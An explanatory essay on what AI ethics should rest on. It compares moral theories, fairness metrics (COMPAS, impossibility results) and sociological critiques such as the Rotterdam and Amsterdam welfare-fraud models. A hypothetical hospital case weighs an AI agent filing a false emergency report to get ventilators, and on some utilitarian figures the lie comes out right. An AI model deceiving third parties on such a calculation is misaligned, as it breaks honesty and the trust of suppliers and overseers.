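# What should the applied ethics of AI rest on? Consequentialist, technical and sociological approaches

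## The questions an ethics of AI has to answer

The ethics of artificial intelligence is a branch of applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with what people should do in a particular field, such as medicine or business. It covers topics from biased lending software to the conduct of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists contribute to the field, but they do not agree on its methods or starting point. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti contrasts AI ethics with clinical ethics and research ethics, which have standard training, recognised professional roles and textbooks.

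### Three questions under one name

Some of the disagreement arises because the label "ethics of AI" covers several separate questions. One is what people should do with AI, such as whether a bank may let software decide on loans, and who is responsible for the harm if the software gets it wrong. Another is how AI systems should behave, which designers have to settle as soon as a system can receive conflicting instructions. A third is what, if anything, people owe to AI systems. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro (2006) distinguished nearly the same questions for robots: the ethics of the people who design and use robots, the ethical systems that designers build into robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots.

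Asaro regarded all of these as aspects of one issue, the distribution of moral responsibility in a "socio-technical system", meaning a machine together with the people and institutions around it. This view works well for the conduct of people and machines, but less well for duties towards machines. Philosophers distinguish a moral agent, a being whose conduct others can judge right or wrong, from a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives simple animals as an example of patients that are not agents, since they feel pain but cannot make justified choices. If an AI system were ever a patient but not an agent, a complete account of who was responsible for its actions would still leave out how people ought to treat it.

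Answering one question therefore does not settle the others. Someone can believe that hospitals should use AI to allocate beds, that the software should never deceive anyone, and that nobody owes the software anything. They can change their mind about any one of these without changing the other two.

### Ratti's classification

Ratti sorts existing work differently, by what the researcher examines. He distinguishes an AI system's functional characteristics (its tasks and the goals they serve) from its structural characteristics (the training data, the learning procedure, the resulting model and the standards practitioners follow in putting these together).

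Ratti uses "ethics and AI" for work that compares a system's functions with moral commitments people already hold, such as human rights, with little attention to the system's internals. For example, a philosopher needs only a basic knowledge of the technology to argue that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. "Ethics in AI" is the attempt to build moral commitments into the structure of the system, for example by choosing a statistical measure of fairness and modifying the model until it meets that measure. "Ethics of AI" is the study of how AI systems and the practices around them, such as medicine or higher education, shape each other.

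Ratti uses a health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues investigated in 2019 as one example of why the surrounding practice matters. The software used past health care spending as a proxy for medical need, which is reasonable only for people who can get care. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients, even though it appeared to be well calibrated across races. Ratti argues that it would have been difficult to foresee this from the system's design and purpose alone, without knowing who has access to care.

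Ratti then uses the classification to answer some well-known complaints. Luke Munn has argued that published principles for AI are so abstract that they are meaningless, and that nothing happens to those who ignore them. In Ratti's view, this judges ethics *and* AI by the standard of ethics *in* AI. Engineers need precise specifications, but people weigh principles against each other rather than applying them like rules that settle a case. Like a constitution, principles give general orientation and leave the detailed standards to the communities that live under them. Sina Fazelpour and David Danks object that off-the-shelf fairness tools take moral concepts for granted, when choosing between those concepts needs philosophical argument. Ratti thinks this makes the opposite mistake, because the argument is work for people in ethics *and* AI, and the toolmakers need not supply it.

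This defence is more convincing about abstraction than about enforcement. Courts enforce constitutions, but a company that disregards its own published principles may face no penalty. The division of labour that Ratti favours, in which some people set the commitments and others implement them, also works only if somebody implements them. Still, the general point holds, since a study of hospital practice is not wrong just because it gives a programmer nothing to code. The classification covers the first two questions above but not the last, because none of Ratti's definitions mentions duties towards an AI system.

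### What it means to apply ethics

Proposals to "ground" the ethics of AI in a moral theory depend on how one understands applied ethics. Medical ethicists have debated this for half a century and developed three models.

On the deductive model, the ethicist adopts a general theory, adds the facts of the case and derives a verdict. The foundation is then a premise from which the rest of the subject follows, and if it is false, the verdicts lose their support. The model is attractive because a general theory may rank ordinary duties when they conflict, which was Henry Sidgwick's argument for utilitarianism in the nineteenth century. A theory also helps people justify their decisions and keep them consistent.

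The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* describes how most of bioethics nevertheless moved away from this model. Philosophers could not agree on which theory to apply, and the public had no obvious reason to accept a policy because an ethicist was a Kantian. Arthur Caplan pointed out that the people involved in a case often dispute what the moral problem is, which leaves no settled problem to apply a theory to. Stephen Toulmin observed that members of a national commission on research with human subjects, on which he served, agreed fairly easily on difficult cases despite holding opposed moral theories. This suggests that their verdicts did not come from their theories, though it does not show that the verdicts were right or that a theory could not have improved them.

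Tom Beauchamp and James Childress offered an alternative in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). They worked from four mid-level principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (helping others), nonmaleficence (not harming them) and justice. Beauchamp was a rule-utilitarian and Childress a Christian deontologist, but the approach did not require them to agree on a moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* explain that the principles bind only prima facie, meaning that each holds unless another outweighs it, and that they have no fixed order of priority. A foundation in this sense is common ground that people can reach from several theories, or from the "common morality" that Beauchamp and Childress think all people share. The drawback is that when two principles conflict, there is no ranking to decide between them. Much of the work that Ratti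 calls "ethics and AI" follows this model, often with explicit reference to medicine.

The remaining model is reflective equilibrium. The ethicist starts with considered judgements, which there is special reason to trust, and general principles that seem plausible. When a principle and a judgement clash, the ethicist revises one of them, and keeps adjusting until the whole set fits together. According to *Outline of the Dual Value Theory*, the central assumption is that no level of moral thinking, whether foundational principle, mid-level principle, rule or judgement about a case, deserves priority over the others. A "foundation" is then only the most general principle in the set. It organises the rest, but a sufficiently bad result in a particular case counts as evidence against it.

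The claim that the ethics of AI should rest on utilitarianism therefore means different things under different methods. If utilitarianism has an unwelcome implication, a deductivist can dismiss the intuition against it as mistaken, provided the argument for utilitarianism is strong enough. Someone working by reflective equilibrium has to count the implication as a reason against utilitarianism. A defender of mid-level principles may accept utilitarianism as one of several justifications for beneficence, while denying that anyone else has to accept it.

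### The moral theories

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences, either its own or those of something related to it, such as a rule. This leaves open what makes consequences good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, even the absurd theory that acts are right if they increase the number of goats in Texas would be consequentialist.

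Utilitarianism fills the gap with welfare, counted impartially, so that a benefit to one individual matters as much as a similar benefit to any other. Jeremy Bentham, one of its founders, understood welfare as pleasure and the absence of pain; preference utilitarians measure it by how far an individual's preferences are satisfied. The total version ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare:

W(x) = w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + wₙ(x)

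Here wᵢ(x) is the welfare of individual i in outcome x, and x is better than y exactly when W(x) is greater than W(y). The distribution of welfare makes no difference in itself, so an outcome with welfare levels of 9 and 1 is as good as one with levels of 5 and 5.

Since nobody knows for certain what an act will lead to, choices should be based on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability given the act.

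EV(a) = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₖVₖ

Consequentialists disagree about whether an act's rightness depends on its actual or expected consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies in a freak accident on the way. Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly, if rightness depends on actual consequences, but rightly if it depends on reasonably expected ones.

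Deontological views hold that duties or rights require or forbid some acts, even when violating those duties or rights would have better results. Some deontologists begin with what an agent may do, others with the claims of the people the act affects. Virtue ethics starts from good character and practical judgement, and identifies the right act by what a virtuous person would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Theory and Bioethics* calls this the "who" of ethics as opposed to the "what". Contractualism, in T. M. Scanlon's version, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. Contractualists compare the objections each person could raise, without adding them together.

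The distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure matters a great deal for machines. A criterion of rightness specifies what makes an act right, and a decision procedure is the method an agent should use to choose. Most utilitarians, Bentham included, offer a criterion and never proposed that anyone calculate all the consequences of every act, so the objection, often made, that nobody could do this does not count against them. For example, the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best way for most people to get a good return may be to buy an index fund. A utilitarian can likewise recommend firm rules, or even ordinary moral intuition, because people who try to calculate utility tend to miscalculate. The criterion is still useful for choosing between procedures and revising them.

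### A hospital case

Suppose a hospital puts an AI agent in charge of allocating beds and lets it order equipment. One night four patients need ventilators that the hospital does not have. The supplier ships first to hospitals that declare an emergency, and the agent finds that a false report of a ward failure would get the ventilators there in time.

A utilitarian considers the effects on everybody. In this invented example, welfare is measured in lives saved or lost compared with being honest. If the lie succeeds, four patients survive who would have died. If the supplier detects it, no ventilators come, and slower deliveries later lead to ten more deaths. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected value of lying is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 lives, so lying is better. At 30 per cent it is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2, so honesty is better. If the ventilators would otherwise have saved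 two patients in another hospital, a successful lie saves only two more lives overall, and the expected value at 20 per cent falls to 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4.

So the answer depends on estimates that the agent could easily get wrong. A utilitarian might conclude that the lie would be right on the first set of figures, and still want hospitals to install agents that never file false reports. If many agents made such estimates, some would make mistakes, and suppliers would learn to disbelieve all the agents.

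A deontologist considers the lie itself and the supplier's right not to be deceived. There is a duty to help the four patients, but it does not justify every means of helping them. Strict deontologists would hold this for any number of patients, while moderate ones accept that saving enough lives could override the duty not to deceive.

The case is awkward for a virtue ethicist because truthfulness and dedication to the patient's good are both virtues of a good physician, and here they conflict. A wise administrator would probably try to avoid the choice, perhaps by telling the supplier the truth and asking for help, or by calling other hospitals. It is also unclear whether a program has a character to assess, so a virtue ethicist may instead assess the managers who let it file reports unsupervised.

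A contractualist considers whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits hospitals to lie in emergencies. Each of the four patients has a very strong objection to a rule of strict honesty. But a patient elsewhere who would die because a ventilator was diverted has an equally strong objection to the lie, and a contractualist does not decide simply by counting four against one.

Most of this concerns how the agent should behave. Whether the hospital should have given it such authority is a question about how people should act. The staff could wrong the agent by wiping it afterwards only if it were a moral patient, and nothing in the case so far bears on that.

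Some people who work on the ethics of AI treat it as an engineering task of specifying how systems should behave, building them accordingly and measuring the result. Others study the institutions that make and use AI, and judge the technology by who gains power from it and whom it harms. A third group objects that both approaches overlook the program itself as an agent and perhaps as a being with interests. One proposed remedy is to base the whole subject on consequentialism, usually utilitarianism. People disagree about whether the subject needs such a foundation and whether consequentialism can provide it.

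## The technical approach: ethics as a specification for systems

The technical approach treats the ethics of AI as an engineering task and covers most of what Ratti calls "ethics in AI". In *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Symons describes how the field has moved since about 2016 towards practical, often highly technical solutions to problems of privacy, transparency, security, fairness and bias.

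The main argument for the approach is that nobody can enforce a requirement that can't be tested, because a company accused of breaking it can always reply that it understood the words differently. Suppose a hospital requires its bed-allocation agent to be honest. Managers, suppliers and regulators can all accept this and still disagree about whether a particular report broke the rule. If the hospital instead requires every emergency report to match an entry in the ward's log, an auditor can check a thousand reports and count the failures.

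Precision also makes it easier to see what a requirement involves. Differential privacy, which Symons gives as an example, is a way of adding random noise to published statistics so that outsiders can hardly tell whether a given person's records were in the data. The formal condition is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

M is the procedure that produces the published result, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ only in one person's records, S is any set of possible results, and ε is a number the designer chooses. With ε = 0.1, adding someone's records can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 per cent. This guarantee is far more definite than a promise to respect privacy, and a mathematician can prove that a procedure meets it. It also makes plain that choosing ε means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

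### From a principle to an audit

To turn "be fair" into a working system, engineers begin with a metric. One source is a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline that compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. If a firm hires 50 of every 100 male applicants and 35 of every 100 female applicants, women's selection rate is 70 per cent of men's, below the guideline's threshold of 80 per cent.

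The metric then becomes a constraint in training. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe how researchers often fix a definition of fairness and combine it with accuracy in a single quantity for the computer to minimise. A simple version is:

prediction error + λ × (difference between the groups on the metric)

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to narrow the gap. Other researchers alter the training data, or leave the model unchanged and adjust its outputs.

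For agents that learn by trial and error, designers can change the reward instead. The survey *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called ethics shaping, which adds reward for ethical choices and subtracts it for unethical ones. The method infers ethical rules from records of human behaviour, assuming that most of that behaviour is ethical, so designers do not have to write the rules themselves. An agent trained on the records of a discriminatory employer would therefore learn to discriminate. Learning from human preferences, now a common way to train language models, likewise depends on whose judgements are used.

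The last step is to audit the system and act on failures. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes gates at every stage from data collection to monitoring after release. A metric gate sets thresholds for performance and safety, a governance gate covers law, rights and procedure, and an "eco" gate sets budgets for carbon and water. If a system misses a threshold, the company holds it at that stage or returns to an earlier version, records the failure and reports it to a designated person. Catapang compares this to circuit breakers and fail-safe mechanisms in other engineering fields. The proposal uses existing fairness metrics. There is no evidence yet on how well the gates work, but Catapang has published the criteria for success in advance so that nobody can adjust the thresholds to fit the results.

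### Why fairness measures conflict

The dispute over COMPAS is the best example of a conflict that precise definitions exposed. COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

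Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides had the figures right, and that no adjustment could have satisfied both. Her result uses four quantities, each of which applies to one group at a time:

- p, the base rate, is the proportion of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of the people flagged as high risk who reoffend.
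- FNR, the false negative rate, is the proportion of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the proportion of non-reoffenders whom the program flags.

Northpointe's standard, predictive parity, requires equal PPV in both groups. ProPublica's, error rate balance, requires equal FPR and equal FNR.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the program correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

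FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but the base rate p differs, FPR must differ too, unless the program makes no false flags or catches nobody. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each and base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, and the program has a PPV of 80 per cent and an FNR of 20 per cent in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
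| – flagged (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| – not flagged (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| – flagged (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| – not flagged (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |
| PPV | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| FNR | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| FPR | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A (20%) as in group B (5%). Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more flags, including more false ones, and the false ones fall on fewer non-reoffenders. If a flag adds twelve months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in group A serve on average 12 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.8 months more than those in group B.

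In the Broward County data on 6,150 black and white defendants, recorded reoffending rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Chouldechova found that COMPAS met predictive parity at any "high risk" cut-off of 4 or above. Because the reoffending rates differed, its error rates had to differ too. More serious criminal records did not account for the whole gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

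Chouldechova lists three ways to trade the measures off. One is to accept unequal false positive rates, as in the table. Another is to equalise PPV and false positive rates and let false negative rates differ, but the program can then miss far more reoffenders. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5 per cent, it would have to miss 80 per cent of the group's reoffenders, or 400 people instead of 100. For black defendants in Broward County, it would have to miss around 70 per cent.

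The remaining possibility is to equalise both error rates and let PPV differ. Chouldechova thinks giving up predictive parity may be the best choice in some cases. If designers left group A alone and let group B's false positive rate rise to 20 per cent, the program would wrongly flag 160 people in group B instead of 40, and only half of its flags in that group would be correct. A separate cut-off for each group would usually be less wasteful, but two people with the same score could then get different ratings because of their race.

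Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions. Calibration requires that, in each group, about 30 per cent of people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The other two, the balance conditions, require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too.

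To see why these conflict, call the average score of reoffenders x and that of non-reoffenders y. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate, so in each group:

p = px + (1 − p)y

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. So the conditions are compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximate versions of the three conditions require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

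The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a panel of judges working without software. Abandoning the algorithm would therefore not remove the conflict, though it could make the conflict harder to see. The theorem supports the technical approach, since people had argued about bias in sentencing for decades without stating the problem so clearly.

### What measurement leaves out

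Critics of the technical approach object that it keeps only the parts of an ethical idea that someone can measure. Engineers can reduce facial recognition's error rates for women and people of colour, for example, but if a government uses the system to track political opponents, greater accuracy helps it track more of them. An explanation of how a program reached a decision does not show that the decision was justified. Differential privacy protects a person's own records, but a study that meets the standard can still reveal that people in her neighbourhood have a high rate of some disease, and an insurer can use this against her whether or not she took part.

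The technical approach may also narrow what researchers study. Those who look for problems with technical solutions may spend years on fairness metrics and give little attention to the wages of the people who label training data, a topic that falls under studies of labour and power.

Even the measurable part may rest on poor measurements. Chouldechova points out that her data record only who was caught, not who reoffended. In 2015, US police forces cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. In the worked example, half the people in each group might really reoffend, while police catch all the reoffenders in group A but only 40 per cent of those in group B. The records would then show base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, as in the table, but 300 of the 800 apparent non-reoffenders in group B would have reoffended. The formula would still hold for the recorded figures,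 but it would give a false picture of who had suffered an injustice.

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that result from leaving the social setting out of the model. In the framing trap, designers assess the software when they should assess the whole system it is part of. A court's risk tool produces a score, but the defendant's release depends on the judge. Suppose a tool has a false positive rate of 10 per cent in both groups. If the judge always follows its high-risk ratings for group A but only half the time for group B, the court will detain 10 per cent of the harmless defendants in group A and 5 per cent in group B. The designer's guarantee of equal false positive rates would hold for the tool but not for the court's decisions.

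The portability trap is moving a definition of fairness from one setting to another. When software screens job applications, a false positive wastes a little of the employer's time at the interview stage, while a false negative ends a good candidate's chances. In a criminal court, a false positive can keep someone in jail. A company that sells the same "fair" classifier for both purposes ignores this difference.

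The formalism trap is to assume that a formula can capture the full meaning of fairness. Selbst and colleagues observe that the law is concerned mainly with procedure, while most metrics measure outcomes. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but one who fires her for another reason may not, although the outcome is the same. Even the 80 per cent guideline only starts a legal inquiry. A court then considers whether the employer's test was related to the job, and whether the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less. People also disagree about what fairness means and change their minds about it, so designers who fix one definition in code take a side in that dispute.

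The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people change their behaviour in response to a tool. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. A score for dangerousness may lead them to give more weight to confining dangerous people, and less to rehabilitation or other purposes of punishment. Finally, the solutionism trap is to start from a technology and improve it without considering whether anyone should build it.

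### A metric within a wider process

Engineers can reply that, despite these objections, a metric can still be one part of a wider process in which lawyers, managers and the people affected decide what to measure, and someone checks the results after release. Selbst and colleagues largely agree. They do not reject mathematical definitions, but they recommend that designers focus on process and model at least one social element, such as the judge's response. Chouldechova uses formal definitions but describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

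In the worked example, this process would have to decide how to weigh false flags against missed reoffenders. The proposal to cut group A's false positive rate from 20 to 5 per cent while keeping PPV at 80 per cent would reduce the number of people wrongly flagged from 100 to 25, but raise the number of reoffenders missed from 100 to 400. Judged by total harm, the change is worthwhile only if sparing one person a false flag matters more than catching four reoffenders. Chouldechova cites estimates for risk assessment that suggest the opposite, putting the harm of a missed reoffender at between 2.6 and more than 15 times that of a false alarm.

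The change would do more harm than good on those estimates, but they do not settle whether to make it. Any such ratio depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have done no harm, compared with failing to prevent a crime. It also assumes that the harms from the two errors can be added together. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be jailed for crimes they will not commit may refuse to trade that right for a lower crime rate. Others may think that the inequality between the groups is unjust in itself, whatever the total harm. The mathematics shows which combinations of errors are possible but gives no reason to prefer one, and Kleinberg and colleagues state that they make no recommendation.

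So the engineers' reply succeeds as a defence of metrics, but it concedes that the technical approach cannot supply the whole ethics of AI. The value judgements have to come from elsewhere, and the metric then helps people apply them consistently and notice when a system departs from them. The reply is weaker against the charge of solutionism, because Catapang's earliest gate comes at data collection, usually after somebody has decided to build the system. A company could add an earlier review with the power to refuse a project, but that would be a decision about the company's purposes, and no property of the software could replace it.

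### How practitioners reason

If people make the important judgements in the process around the metric, it matters how those people think. For *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) held thirty-minute interviews with eleven people who develop, market or sell AI agents, including software engineers, product managers, an applied scientist and a designer.

Each of them worked through three invented scenarios, divided into ten parts of increasing difficulty. In one, a sales agent meets its targets with aggressive but legal tactics. In another, a scheduling agent gives more work to people who accept irregular hours, which favours men, younger workers and people without children. Some customers also use its recommendations to decide bonuses and promotions. In the third, a purchasing agent moves orders to lower-emission suppliers without the customer's knowledge, which raises costs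 and causes delays.

Roberts and Zarrin expected participants to weigh values such as privacy, fairness and safety, using a list of twelve from an earlier survey. Most of them rarely did. When the researchers grouped the justifications that people actually gave, they found three ways of reasoning:

- Customer-centric reasoning appeals to legality, business results and the customer's freedom to choose, and usually treats the agent as a neutral tool. One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?"
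- Design-centric reasoning looks for safeguards, such as a mechanism to detect a bad strategy or a human who makes the final decision.
- Ethics-centric reasoning appeals to moral responsibility beyond law and company policy. As one product manager put it, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

Most participants had one dominant way of reasoning, and few combined all three. That product manager, for example, reasoned in ethics-centric terms in eight of the ten parts. People in technical jobs tended towards design-centric reasoning, while product and project managers were divided between the other two kinds. Roberts and Zarrin conclude that companies should deliberately bring the different kinds of reasoning together, since a team whose members all reason in the same way may miss what people who reason differently would notice.

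In the scheduling case, a design-centric team might add a check for bias, while a customer-centric team might let each client decide whether to use one. Both systems could be well specified, but the workers' protection would depend on which team wrote the specification.

The study is too small to show how common each kind of reasoning is, or whether people's jobs explain the difference. Participants responded to hypothetical cases and may reason differently when a deadline or a large contract is at stake. Sorting their answers also required considerable interpretation, and Roberts and Zarrin acknowledge that some answers could fit more than one category. They suggest that future studies have several people code the interviews and compare the results. The categories seem hard to apply consistently, since the paper uses one engineering manager's remarks to illustrate design-centric reasoning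 and later describes the same person as consistently customer-focused.

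## The sociological approach: ethics as the study of effects and power

The sociological approach starts with the people around an AI system, including those who pay for it, label its data, act on its output and are affected by the results. In an essay excerpted in Public Seminar, Asaro traces the approach to critics in the 2010s who studied how new software imposed harsh policies on the poor or discriminated against already disadvantaged groups. He describes their aim as "data justice" or "algorithmic justice".

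The case for the approach is that companies and public bodies make AI systems for their own purposes. They train these systems on records of a society in which some groups are poorer or more heavily policed than others, so the errors tend to fall on those groups. These groups also usually have the least say in whether anyone uses the systems. Even if engineers corrected every error, the same people could still make all the decisions.

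The approach also covers the workers behind the software. Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, point out that supposedly autonomous systems depend on people who label images and sort lists for very low pay or none. For example, web users who solve Google's reCAPTCHA puzzles to get past a spam filter have produced training data for self-driving cars and face recognition.

Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, wants ethicists to ask who benefits from any AI system, who gains power over whom, who gets a hearing and what business model drives the product. He thinks the real "alignment" problem is using regulation to align the companies that build AI with what a democratic public wants. He also stresses that many harms are visible only in aggregate. His example is the claim that there is no gender pay gap, only individual women who each earn a competitive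 wage. Someone who looks at one case at a time might find nothing wrong and miss the pattern.

### From a fraud label to an appeal

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries to find out how governments score people on welfare. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code, so Rotterdam's system may be no worse than the systems other cities kept secret. The subject was already sensitive in the Netherlands, where the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families, mostly of migrant background, of benefits fraud (Global Voices, *Undertones*, 2023).

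About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 the city used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to give each of them a risk score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and, through a mistake by the city, the training data.

The training data described people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label included honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. The city had picked some of these people at random and found others through anonymous tips or investigations of a whole group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

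As with the reoffending data that Chouldechova used, such records can show a difference between groups where none exists. If the city found most of the women through tips, which are often accurate, and most of the men at random, the records would show more violations among women even if both groups broke the rules equally often. A model trained on those records would tend to rate women as riskier, and an audit against the same records would not reveal the mistake.

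The training data also underrepresented young people. Age influenced the score more than anything else, and younger people scored higher, yet only 52 people in the data were under 27. A representative sample would have included about 880.

The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance and about 20 measures of language. To test the effect of language, Lighthouse made one copy of the data in which everybody had poor Dutch and another in which everybody had good Dutch. The model flagged people about 2.2 times as often in the copy with poor Dutch. When the journalists changed several characteristics together, it flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men. The city's code included a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

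Some people with high scores received home visits in which investigators reportedly went through their laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city investigated people because of their scores and ended the benefits of hundreds of them. People had difficulty appealing because they did not know what to appeal against. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's copy of a report on the investigation, government-backed auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

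A fairness metric would have revealed some of this if anyone had calculated one. But such a metric compares people on welfare only with one another. Men and women could be falsely flagged at equal rates while investigators searched the laundry of both, and the figures would not show whether people who underpay their taxes are treated the same way. A metric also counts a false flag as one error, whether it leads to a letter or to investigators entering someone's bedroom.

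The city had a reasonable aim. People on welfare must report changes in their circumstances, and the sooner the city notices a change, the less debt builds up. Lighthouse acknowledges that it never received the fraud labels, so it could not check whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often. The city suspended the model in 2021, after its own tests found bias it could not remove.

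### A more careful attempt in Amsterdam

One might conclude that Rotterdam was simply careless. Amsterdam, however, set out to build a fair model and still failed, as Lighthouse Reports found in a later investigation. Its model used only 15 inputs, none of which referred explicitly to gender or ethnicity, and was of a kind that people can inspect. The results for the first version depended on the measure:

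| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on every measure but the last. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It gave some training cases more weight than others, and in tests most of the gap between people with Western and non-Western nationalities disappeared.

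In a live pilot in the summer of 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The city had hoped for fewer investigations but mostly got more. It shelved the project that November.

Mühlhoff would probably not be surprised. He regards researchers who look for bias in AI systems as doing free work for the industry, since a corrected system is easier to sell. But in Amsterdam the measurements persuaded the city to stop. Stopping did not end the unfairness, because the caseworkers' old method had also wrongly investigated women more often than men. Critics of an algorithm need figures for whatever will replace it, and the technical approach is good at producing them.

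### Which uses of power are wrong

Describing who holds power does not show that anyone has too much of it. Judges have power over defendants, and few people think this is wrong in itself. Mühlhoff accepts the point and describes ethics as a two-step process. Ethicists first examine how interests and history have shaped the way people think about a technology, including their own assumptions, and then make judgements and support particular regulations. He warns that scholars who never stop questioning leave the decisions to others.

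The second step requires norms, and writers in this tradition rely on several. One is justice, meaning equal treatment. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights has found that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. Another is human welfare, which Birhane and van Dijk make their primary concern. Mühlhoff's demand that the state control imbalances of power is close to what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls non-domination. Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do. The welfare recipient who might get a visit at any time, for reasons nobody will explain, is a clear example.

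These norms all count against what Rotterdam did, but they can imply different alternatives. In random checks, about 21 per cent of recipients had broken a rule. The city's documents describe the model as 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, the model's rate would be about 31.5 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 investigations would find 315 violations and needlessly investigate 685 people. Finding as many violations through random selection would require investigating 1,500 people, 1,185 of them needlessly.

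The lottery treats everyone equally but leads to 500 more needless investigations. Someone concerned only with total welfare might therefore prefer the model, unless the resentment and fear it causes among migrants outweigh the harm of those extra investigations. Someone concerned with equal treatment would prefer the lottery. A defender of non-domination may care less about how people are selected than about whether investigators have to give reasons and whether an independent body can overrule them.

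Neither Mühlhoff nor Birhane and van Dijk give a rule for ranking these norms. The sociological approach identifies harms that a metric leaves out, but like the technical approach, it needs a standard from elsewhere to weigh them. A sociologist could reply that the public should rank the norms, provided that the people affected have a real say.

### Why Dai treats AI as a political outcome

Dai (2024) defends a version of this reply in *Beyond Personhood*. She first asks whether an AI system could itself answer for a harm, and considers two views of agency.

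She calls the first view mechanistic and takes it from *Group Agency* by Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent in this sense has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two differ. A language model plausibly qualifies, because its weights and activations represent the world, its training and the user's prompt give it a goal, and it acts by producing text. Dai thinks many researchers go from this to treating models as moral agents. For example, they give models questionnaires that psychologists designed for people, and one team reported that GPT-4 had the moral development of a graduate student.

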